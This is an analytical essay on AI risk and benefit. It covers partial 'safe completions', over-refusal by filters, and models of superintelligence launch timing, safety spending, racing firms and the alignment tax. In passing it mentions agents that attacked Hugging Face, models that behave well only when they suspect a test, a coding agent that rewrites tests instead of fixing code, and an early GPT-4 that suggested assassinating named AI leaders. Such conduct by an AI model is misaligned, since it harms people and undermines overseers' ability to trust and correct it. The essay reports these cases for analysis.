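Models can answer part of a request. OpenAI introduced a training method for this, which it calls safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier training had taught models to judge whether a request was acceptable and then comply or refuse. The new method bases the reward on the answer. An unsafe answer gets no reward, and a safe answer gets more reward the more helpful it is. Someone who asks which cleaning products make poisonous gas can learn what never to mix and what to do after breathing the gas in, without learning how to produce a large amount. OpenAI found that this made its models both safer and more helpful on requests that could serve good or bad ends. But partial answers make testing harder, because counting refusals doesn't separate a careful partial answer from a dangerous one with a warning attached. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of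 18 models answered some of the riskiest prompts partially and with caveats.

Developers can also check who is asking. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field models with looser biology filters. Anthropic also says it has enrolled the first participants in a program, run with the US government, for using Mythos-class models in biological research. Verification helps because many legitimate users can avoid the stricter filters, and misuse should be rarer among them. It works less well for students, small companies and researchers in countries the US government distrusts. It also doesn't show what a qualified person intends, and the people Anthropic blocked in September were scientists.

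Finally, developers can state in writing that refusing has downsides. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats excessive caution as a failure and tells the model not to assume that an unhelpful answer is automatically safe. It suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. The table is based on the same reasoning. The right policy is to help with some requests even if a few of the senders mean harm, and to refuse others even if only one in a million does.

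Such a principle has no effect on requests that a filter blocks before they reach the model. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the filter in front of Opus 5 blocked nearly three times as many requests as the model refused, so the filter needs its own principles. Anthropic's biology filter has a separate constitution that lists what to block and what to allow. Before retraining that filter in August, the company rewrote the constitution to describe the harmless uses in detail.

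## Calculating how much risk the benefits would justify

People can correct a biology filter that is too strict or too loose, because nearly everyone would survive the mistake. The stakes are much higher with superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, because it might cure most diseases or kill everyone. Researchers' estimates of how large a risk of extinction those cures would justify range from about 2% to 97%, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

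### Bostrom's surgery patient

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die during surgery, but without it the disease will kill him fairly soon. Bostrom thinks this comparison fits better than Russian roulette, which some critics of AI prefer, because a person can stay safe by refusing to play roulette, while people will still die of age and disease if they don't build superintelligence.

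He assumes that the average person alive today has 40 years left. If superintelligence works, new medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a risk of failure x, launching now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

So x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success brought only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67%.

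The 97% figure is easy to misread because it compares launching today with never launching, a choice few people face. A patient who could live another ten years would be foolish to accept surgery with a 3% chance of survival today if the odds might rise to 80% by then.

### When to stop waiting

Bostrom therefore also considers when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let P be the risk that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety research reduces P at a rate k. If the launch happens today, someone alive now can expect to live another (1 − P)/m₁ years.

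Suppose everyone waits one more year. People who survive the wait gain that year of life. The launch also becomes safer by about kP, which is worth kP/m₁ years. On the other hand, each person has a chance m₀ of dying during the wait, and so of losing the (1 − P)/m₁ years. Waiting is worthwhile when

1 + kP/m₁ > m₀(1 − P)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in P gives

P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k).

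People should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it falls to it. (A year is only for illustration. The result is exact for very short waits.)

With Bostrom's numbers, m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If risk falls by 10% a year, k is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and the threshold is 0.0243/0.130, about 19%. A risk that starts at 50% takes ln(0.50/0.186)/0.105, or 9.4 years, to fall to that threshold. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists the same figure in its table of optimal delays, and the formula in its appendix is equivalent to the one above.

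About 21% of people would die during those 9.4 years, and the launch would then carry a 19% risk for the rest. So 64% of the people alive at the start would get the long life, compared with 50% with an immediate launch.

The formula gives quite different waits for other rates of safety progress:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
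| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

These match Bostrom's table. (One of his other entries looks like a copying error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he lists 14.3 years, the same as for 80%, but his formula gives 31.4.) A starting risk of 50% justifies a long wait only if safety research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very slow, no wait is justified, because people would die waiting for little improvement. If it is very fast, only a short wait is justified.

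### A death rate that is too high

Bostrom gets m₀ by dividing one by 40 years, so in his model 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. The actual figure is about 0.76%, or 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people. People alive today have roughly 40 years left on average, but most of the deaths will come late in that period, while the model spreads them evenly. It therefore overstates the death rate in the first years of waiting more than threefold.

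Putting 0.76% into the formula lowers the threshold from 19% to about 6% and lengthens the wait from a 50% starting risk from 9.4 years to about 20. This overcorrects somewhat, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. Under Bostrom's other assumptions, the right wait is probably about 13 to 19 years.

At the real death rate, about 0.76% of the people now alive would die during a year's delay, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death. As a rule of thumb, then, a year's delay is worth it for people now alive if it lowers the chance that everyone dies by more than roughly 0.76 percentage points. For a month's delay, the threshold is about 0.06 points. The earlier estimates of the harm from delay assumed that AI would prevent only some deaths, so under that assumption an even smaller reduction in risk is enough.

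### Discounting, risk aversion and a short pause

A year of life eight centuries from now counts as much as next year in these calculations. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century away counts for only about 5% of a year now. Most of the 1,400 years then hardly matter, and the largest risk worth taking, if the choice is now or never, drops from 97% to 44%.

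That 44% comes from adding the discount rate to both death rates: 1 − (0.0007 + 0.03)/(0.025 + 0.03). This ordinary assumption changes the acceptable risk a lot, but it has less effect on timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, discounting lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait drops to 6.7 years, because people then lose more by postponing it.

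Bostrom also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them. He represents this by valuing x years of life at x^0.74, a curve based on studies of how people value health. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so a person would want at least a 60% chance of winning. When this is combined with discounting and the better life, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years. Even with this aversion to risk, launching then carries a 21% risk of killing everyone.

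In the last main version of the model, safety research speeds up once the dangerous system exists, because researchers can study it directly. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for a year, and much more slowly after that. Whether the starting risk is 20% or 50%, the best policy in that scenario is to finish the system and then wait 1.3 years before deploying it. That pause roughly halves the risk. If developers could also choose when to finish the system, they should often finish it quickly and then pause before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

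He also lets developers test the system during the pause and decide as results come in. They wait longer if it keeps failing and launch sooner if it keeps passing. In one scenario this brings the average launch forward by about two years. In another it delays the launch by almost as long but lowers the risk by about three percentage points. Waiting for information has the same value here as in the example of the hospital's dosing model, but only if developers act on what they learn.

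The burst of safety progress is only an assumption, though a plausible one, since researchers learned things from misbehaving agents in 2026 that they couldn't have learned from theory. But pausing just before deployment protects people only if an undeployed system is fairly harmless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Why a richer world may not be worth the risk

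Before estimating how much to spend on reducing AI risk, Charles Jones asked how much risk faster growth would justify. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average, but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. He admits that he made up the 1%. Society chooses how many years, T, to use the AI. Consumption then grows from c₀ to c₀e^(0.1T), and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T).

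One more year of use is worthwhile as long as the extra growth is worth more than the lives at risk:

g > δ × v.

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Based on American agencies' figures, a year of life is worth around $250,000, and average annual consumption was about $40,000, so v is about 6. If g/δ = 10, society should use the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10.

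How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With γ = 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $2 million to $4 million. The value of a year of life then rises slowly, as 6 + ln(c/c₀), and reaches 10 only when people are 55 times as rich. That takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction along the way.

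With γ = 2, well-being is 7 − c₀/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c/c₀ − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. Society should therefore stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever curve is right. Nobody knows the yearly risk, yet when γ = 1, doubling it changes the answer from 40 years of use to none.

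Jones then considers a single risk at the moment people adopt the AI, followed by permanently faster growth. He calculates the largest such risk worth taking, with and without longer lives:

| Curvature (γ) | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth wouldn't change the middle column much. When γ is 2, it could raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so people with no other prospect of growth should accept at most a 1/7 (14%) risk to get it. Ordinary growth would deliver part of that gain anyway, which lowers the limit to about 7%. When γ is close to 1, well-being has a much higher ceiling, so infinite wealth would raise the limit from 35% to 93%.

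Longer lives justify much more risk because extra years don't lose value as quickly as extra money does. Someone who can already buy everything they want still wants another healthy year. In Jones's example, doubling life expectancy from 100 years to 200 raises the acceptable risk about sixfold for γ = 2. This also explains most of the gap between Jones and Bostrom, whose 1,400 years are a gain in life rather than in wealth. A person who expects AI to bring mainly cheaper goods and services should accept very little risk, while someone who expects it to end ageing could rationally accept a lot more.

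Medical results so far are closer to the first expectation, since no AI system has measurably lengthened the average lifespan, let alone doubled it.

### Money instead of time

Besides waiting, society could lower the risk by spending on safety. In a later paper, Jones's baseline estimate for this spending is 15.8% of national income when the extinction risk is 1%. Even that much spending, kept up for ten years, would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.67%, partly because he assumes that half of the risk would remain no matter how much was spent.

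Since the inputs are guesses, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of it that could be avoided from none to all, and the effectiveness of spending from zero to nearly perfect. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income. It was zero in a third of the runs and at least 1% in about two thirds.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's income, mainly through reduced economic activity, in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount, but it shows that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of death smaller than the one many AI researchers report.

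These calculations support spending more on safety much better than they support delaying AI. Spending on alignment research reduces people's consumption somewhat, but it delays a cure only if it diverts researchers or chips from work on that cure.

### What a month of delay buys

Gan earlier modeled a laboratory moving computing power from customers to safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines when a delay reduces danger, which it divides into two parts. Running a dangerous model is risky for as long as it runs, and building a stronger one adds more risk. A pause removes only the risk of building, but during the pause safety researchers learn things that make all later models less dangerous.

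A short pause lowers the total danger when

m × A > w.

A is the danger still to come, m is the fraction of it that a month of research removes, and w is the danger of running the current model for that month. Delay reduces the total danger when researchers learn quickly and most of the danger is still to come. If they learn nothing, m is zero and each month of delay only adds w.

Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, moving at full speed from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that people lose control of AI. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance means H = 1.386. A month of research at the usual pace removes 8.6% of the remaining H (a little less once compounding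 is counted), and a month with the first model adds 0.002 to H. A month's pause at the start therefore lowers H by about 0.12 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

If losing control meant that everyone died, those three percentage points would be worth about 250 million lives in expectation. About 5 million people die each month from all causes. With risk this high, the case for a first month's pause is overwhelming if the research works about as well as Gan assumes. The same pause becomes less valuable as development goes on, and after about 16 of the 18 months it does more harm than good, because the model already running is dangerous and little of the danger is left to prevent.

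This conflicts with Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause at the end. Gan found that a later pause could be better if stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless later. Under both conditions, the best time to start a year's pause is month 9, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. If only one condition holds, waiting gains almost nothing. The main difference is that all the danger in Bostrom's model comes at launch, whereas much of the danger in Gan's comes from developing and running the models.

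Gan also asks whether a regulator could promise both a monthly limit on danger and a limit on delay. In the example, the danger limit is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and no milestone may arrive more than a year late. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers have to halve its danger almost six times. At the assumed productivity, that takes 17 months with every chip used for safety research. Including the year's delay, 30 months are available. If safety research is less than 17/30 (57%) as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both limits.

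One plan that does work needs safety research to be 69% productive. The laboratory spends a year on safety research alone, then develops its models as it would have before, using the computing power it has gained in the meantime to continue the safety work. Even at that lower productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have had in the first two years. Gan points out that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so a regulator today could only guess whether both limits can be met.

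### Two firms that can't see each other stop

These calculations all assume that somebody can choose the date, but in practice several companies are competing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how competition changes the outcome. In its model, two firms each decide when to stop improving their technology. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Better technology also raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and that risk disappears once both have stopped.

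A rational firm that knows the danger continues as long as a small step forward raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance that the step causes the disaster. In one of the paper's examples, better technology raises the value of the market by 30% per unit of progress. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, they stop when the hazard reaches 0.3 per unit. If the more advanced firm wins more of the market, progress also lets a firm take customers from its rival, and two equally matched firms may continue until the hazard reaches 0.8.

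If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and want to stop too. But if firms take too long to notice, one that stops loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains. Both may then race forever, which makes the disaster certain.

Distrust has a similar effect. If each firm thinks its rival is likely enough to be the kind that never stops, both race until the disaster comes. Faster detection doesn't always help, because a firm may then wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is fast enough.

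The model has just two firms, and stopping is permanent, so the numbers don't transfer to real companies. It also probably understates the problem, because its firms care about losing their own profits but not about other people's lives. Even without rivalry, they might stop too late for the public. So even if a calculation finds the ideal launch date, firms may not launch on it. If competition would otherwise bring the launch much too early, a policy that delays it until a year after the ideal date could still be an improvement.

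### People who don't exist yet

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, the lives of people who might exist in the future also count, and extinction would prevent all of them.

Bostrom made the best-known argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). If humanity eventually settles other galaxies, an enormous number of people could live there. Every year of delay wastes some of that potential, but the galaxies will last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of it, while extinction loses all of it. Since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years, Bostrom concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He noted that the conclusion is different for someone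 who cares only about existing people, who would die before a long delay ended.

For someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, deaths from old age don't count against waiting, but other threats to humanity do, such as a war or an engineered pandemic. If these have a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, the launch rule's threshold becomes 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 1%. From a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 38 years instead of 9. The wait still has a limit because the other threats add up.

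Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize and a critic of slowing AI down, disputes the argument from astronomical stakes. An asteroid that killed everyone would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but if misaligned AI replaced humanity, the AI systems could build a large civilisation of their own. From an impartial point of view, their lives might be worth as much as the human lives they replaced. If so, the distant future gives no clear reason to delay, and the remaining consideration is the benefit to people alive now, which favours speed.

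Barnett is right that the two disasters differ, and the 2003 argument doesn't separate them. But his reply cancels that argument only if the expected loss from replacing a human civilisation with an AI one is almost exactly zero, or if people have no idea whether the replacement would be better or worse. If the AI civilisation would be worth 90% as much as a human one, losing the other 10% would still make a one-percentage-point reduction in risk worth a million years of delay. Nobody knows whether AI systems can have experiences, and if they can't, a universe full of them might contain nothing of value.

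Most people probably hold a view between these two. They care about their grandchildren and would mind if humanity ended, but wouldn't let everyone alive today die for the sake of people a million years from now. In Jones's spending model, moderate concern for the future, such as counting one future population the size of today's, raises the best amount of safety spending from 15.8% of national income to 29.5%.

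However, giving the future more weight can also justify taking more risk. In Jones's growth model, it lowers the acceptable risk if AI brings only wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, because longer lives make every later generation larger and better off. That result follows from adding up well-being over all future people, and some readers will take it as a reason to doubt that method.

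### Who takes the risk

Bostrom's comparison leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient just because the operation would raise his life expectancy. A company that launched superintelligence would be imposing its risks on 8 billion people, most of whom had not been asked.

Defenders of an early launch can answer that a ban also decides for everybody. A dying woman who would accept a 20% risk can't take it if other people block the launch. Since everyone lives with the same decision, no option will have everyone's consent. This is a fair point, but the two sides still aren't on equal terms, because governments can ask their citizens first, a step that a company skips when it launches on its own authority.

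The same launch is also a much better deal for some people than for others. With risk falling 10% a year, the rule gives these thresholds:

| Person | Chance of dying in the next year | Launch once risk is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% | 0% |
| Typical 80-year-old in a rich country | About 5% | 32% |
| Patient with about a year to live | Over 60% | 90% |

The 20-year-old loses nothing by waiting another year, because her death rate is already as low as it would be after a successful launch. For the dying patient, almost any launch is better than none. Bostrom concludes that old, ill and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, and that a society that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. Jones finds something similar for income, since extra money is worth more to people who have little of it.

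Bostrom rejects an argument for favoring the young, which holds that a person has had a full life by about 70, so an early launch endangers people who haven't had theirs for the sake of people who have. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which a successful launch would relieve. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, most of whom would give up no more than a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

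A person's own interests don't determine what she will want. Emma Pierson has a high risk of cancer but still prefers to wait, and a grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake.

### Inputs nobody has measured

The inputs that most affect the result are guesses. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 9 years when success brings 1,400 years of life, and about 20 years when it brings 60. If success brings 1,400 years but risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best not to wait. People who agree about the value of life and the starting risk can therefore disagree about whether to wait at all, just because one of them is more optimistic about alignment research.

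Such models have some value, though they are often dismissed as worthless. Anyone who takes a position on the pace of AI relies on guesses about the same quantities, and writing the guesses down lets others see which ones matter. The models also rule out some positions. Someone who thinks the extinction risk is 30%, and that research is reducing it by a tenth each year, can't defend an immediate launch by pointing to the 62 million people who die annually. A year of that research would lower the risk by three percentage points, about four times the reduction needed to outweigh those deaths.

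The models can't produce a reliable date. The apparent precision of their results (9.4 years, 15.8% of income) comes from the arithmetic.

Bostrom's starting point also assumes that people have no other way to live much longer. If ordinary medicine or narrow AI systems lengthened lives first, waiting would do less harm. In the scenario with the 1.3-year pause, suppose death rates fell to those of a healthy 20-year-old before the launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would grow to 6.3 years, or to 15 years at a lower discount rate. Progress on safe, narrow medical AI therefore makes it easier to justify waiting to launch more dangerous AI.

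### Risk that depends on what people do

In most of Bostrom's calculations, the risk falls over time regardless of who is in charge or what they do. A patient waiting for surgery can assume this about his own risk, because surgery improves without his help. But AI developers are both patient and surgeon, because the risk they face falls only if somebody does the research to reduce it.

A threshold can weaken the effort to reduce risk. Suppose a government announces that companies may launch once the risk is below 19%. A company that gets just below 19% then has no reason to spend more on safety, although a few more months of work might bring the risk down to 10% at little cost. The threshold marks the risk at which further delay stops being worthwhile for a given rate of progress, so it doesn't make 19% acceptable if people could lower the risk faster.

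Bostrom accepts part of this. He says that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Gan's model goes further, because the amount people learn during a pause depends on how they use their computing power. In the example with a 75% chance of catastrophe, Gan's formula puts the chance at about 57% after a year's pause at the start if companies give all their computing power to customers, since safety researchers then learn half as fast as usual. If safety research keeps its usual small share, the chance is 40%, a figure Gan took from the AI Futures Project and used to set the productivity of research. If companies move the computing power they had used for building stronger models into safety research, the chance is 15%. The pause delays every milestone by the same amount in all three cases.

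## Whether safety work holds back useful AI or makes it usable

In the calculations so far, safety takes extra time, money or computing power. Sometimes it takes none of these, as when the robot vacuum's designers have it score how clean the floor is. If most safety work is like this, Claim B, that too much attention to danger delays useful AI, is much weaker than it sounds.

### The alignment tax

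The alignment tax is what a developer loses by making a system aligned. The developer may lose performance, for example if safety training makes the model worse at mathematics. It may also lose money, because safety training uses staff and chips, or time, because the model comes out later.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) gives an exact definition of the lost performance. Let J be a model's score on reasoning problems, θ₀ its weights before safety training and θ its weights afterwards. The tax is

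J(θ₀) − J(θ)

whenever that is above zero. A model that solves 80% of the problems before safety training and 74% afterwards has paid 6 points. One that solves 81% afterwards has paid nothing.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as performance that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice". *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that usefulness must fall. That is the better approach, because some measurements show a loss of usefulness and others do not.

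### How much performance models lose

In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that they had trained further on human feedback. This training made the model worse at translating French and answering questions about a passage, among other tasks. They recovered most of the loss by mixing in the kind of text GPT-3 was first trained on. All the added training took about 1.8% of the computing needed to train GPT-3 itself.

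Anthropic researchers found that spring that the tax depended on model size. Small models got worse at many tasks after training on human feedback, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights did as well as before or better. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before this training and 74.0% after.

The tax also appeared in reasoning models. According to the 2025 survey, Huang and colleagues trained one on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made it safer also did more damage to its other abilities.

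Part of the damage to reasoning seems to come from the training examples rather than from safety itself. Developers usually take safety examples from another model or from people, so the model also has to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary training, this raised reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one set of examples and 21.2% on another, and the models stayed as safe. The further the examples were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning suffered.

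The same method can also cost one model far more than another. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores for two small models as researchers turned up the strength of alignment:

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, strength 0 | Llama 3.1 8B, strength 2 | Qwen2.5 7B, strength 0 | Qwen2.5 7B, strength 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 | 60.0 | 71.4 | 69.3 |
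| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 | 54.7 | 82.2 | 65.5 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.4 | 61.1 |

The paper calls the loss of reasoning ability slight. That is fair for Llama, but Qwen lost a fifth of its mathematics score.

For frontier models, delay is probably the largest part of the tax. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes two delays that Anthropic announced in November 2026. The company will wait 14 days before it lets a new frontier model work on its successor, and it has put off pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every three and a half months, a model released six months late competes with models that can complete tasks about three times as long. After a six-week delay, the competing models' tasks would be about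 30% longer.

### How human feedback made a product

A pure text predictor is awkward to use. When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with more requests, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, answered the question. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For these raters, training on human feedback improved the answers more than making the model over 100 times larger.

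ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained in much the same way, came out in November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users within two months. GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 but never attracted nearly as many users. Paul Christiano and his colleagues had developed the training method in 2017 partly as alignment research, to teach machines goals that nobody can write down as a formula. The method is the best example of safety work that increased the benefits of AI.

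The companies might have found another way to make a usable chatbot. In 2021 Google researchers taught a model to follow instructions by giving it thousands of worked examples, without asking anyone to compare answers. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on those examples, and its raters preferred InstructGPT to the resulting model about 78% of the time. Human feedback clearly worked better, but without it companies would probably still have made chatbots, though later and worse ones.

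### Agents that people can trust with work

People can't give valuable work to an agent that ruins it too often. Suppose an agent saves an accounting firm $200 on each tax return but has a 1% chance of making a mistake that costs $50,000. The expected loss from mistakes is $500 per return, so the firm shouldn't use it. If better training cuts the chance to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $50 and the firm gains $150 per return, even though the agent is no faster than before.

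The people who sell such work often overlook these losses. Majors (2026), in *AI enthusiasts are in a race against time*, recalls a conference talk about finishing a year of software rewrites in a few weeks by prompting an AI. The speaker's colleagues described the same projects as "a horror show", and some teams were still cleaning up months later. This is one anecdote, and the trouble may have come from a lack of skill rather than bad aims. But a coding agent that rewrites a test instead of repairing the program leaves the same kind of mess, and alignment work would prevent that.

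A serious failure can also cause people who weren't involved to lose a technology, as happened with nuclear power in Germany after Fukushima. The closest case in AI is the suspension of Fable 5, which began with a reported weakness in its safeguards. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, an August 2026 blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, says that many people became far more alarmed as they learned about the attack on Hugging Face. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects that repeated incidents could lead governments to slow AI down, and that they will choose a flawed method if nobody has prepared a good one. If so, skipping safety work to save a few weeks could lead to a much longer delay.

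Some developers now describe unsolved alignment as a limit on their own speed. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". If he means it, progress in alignment would let OpenAI build more capable models sooner.

### Rao's case for slower models

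The technology writer Venkatesh Rao (2026) goes further in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, where he argues that slower progress at the frontier would speed up the adoption of AI. The essay's motto, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a saying popular among soldiers.

Suppose an insurer needs six months to test a model, train its staff and connect the model to its records. If a much better model comes out every three months, the one the insurer chose will be two generations old when it goes into use. A manager who expects this may decide to wait, and will have the same reason to wait next year. If models changed once a year, it would make more sense to start now.

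Several people who don't share Rao's conclusion accept parts of this. Arvind Narayanan, interviewed by O'Reilly Media, also thinks that adoption sets the pace. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, rejects the case for pacing but thinks slower progress would give the leading laboratories time to close gaps opened up by their fast-improving models. Slowing down would suit their business, which is a reason to be a little suspicious when they ask for it. Thompson had also noted that Claude Opus 4.5 became so useful in late 2025 largely because Anthropic changed the model's harness, the software that lets it use tools. Improvements like that could continue even if the models themselves stayed the same.

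*Basic argument*, part of a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a stronger claim than Rao needs, which is that the economy can adapt only so fast and AI progress beyond this rate generally brings no benefit. But some users adapt almost immediately, as mathematicians did. An insurer that doesn't install a model until 2028 will also be better off if the models available then are good.

AI companies' revenue was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, which is some evidence against Rao's argument. Models were improving unusually fast at the time, giving customers more reason to buy, and so far this seems to have outweighed any reluctance to commit. Much of the early adoption was in software, though. *The Scaffolding Under the Speed* (Haidar, 2026) points out that coding agents benefit from tools that programmers had spent decades building to record, test and deploy their work. Fields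 such as nursing and teaching have far fewer such tools, so Rao's argument may apply to them but not to programmers.

Nobody has measured which effect is larger. *how much benefit does a pause pace cost us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how much benefit people would lose if frontier training stopped but they could still adapt existing models and reorganise companies around them. Its author hadn't seen a great analysis of this, and Rao's argument depends on that number more than on any other.

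### When safety work competes with products

Safety research and product development compete for computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

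A company that wants to make money probably behaves like this because only some safety work is profitable. Companies quickly fix a chatbot that ignores questions because customers notice, but customers can't tell if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) therefore advises governments and charities to favour alignment work that reduces large risks the most relative to how much it increases usefulness, since companies will pay for the rest anyway.

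Alignment work can also increase risk. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as an anti-AI radical, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field, by name. This model was better aligned with its user than an untrained one would have been, and more dangerous for that reason. (OpenAI never meant to release it.)

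### The quarrel over human feedback

Guest and colleagues also worry that alignment work can advance capabilities more than safeguards. For example, more useful models help researchers build the next ones, and impressive products attract money and talent to the field.

Some alignment researchers think training on human feedback made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which set off a race between the largest technology companies. They also think it didn't solve the hard part of alignment, because a reward model measures only what people approve of. ChatGPT did set off a race, so their first claim is hard to deny.

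Christiano defended the work in January 2023, arguing in part that holding back human feedback would have led people to underestimate what the models could do. He thought progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once someone made the models usable. Google's alternative method supports his argument, since someone probably would have made them usable anyway. Getting a chatbot sooner also gave alignment researchers a real system to study years before agents could attack other companies, but it brought forward the investment that built those agents. Which effect was larger depends on how long the alternative would have taken, and people's guesses about that seem to follow their opinion of OpenAI fairly closely.

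### The dangerous valley

A small improvement in safety can be worse than none if it persuades a developer to release a system that is still too dangerous. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. It arises because a developer earns much of the benefit of a release but bears only part of the harm.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $1 billion and be worth another $1 billion to its users. An accident would do $100 billion of damage, but the developer would go bankrupt after paying $10 billion.

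| Chance of the accident | Developer's expected gain from release | Does it release the model? | Expected result for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | −$1 billion | No | $0 |
| 5% | +$0.5 billion | Yes | −$3 billion |
| 1% | +$0.9 billion | Yes | +$1 billion |

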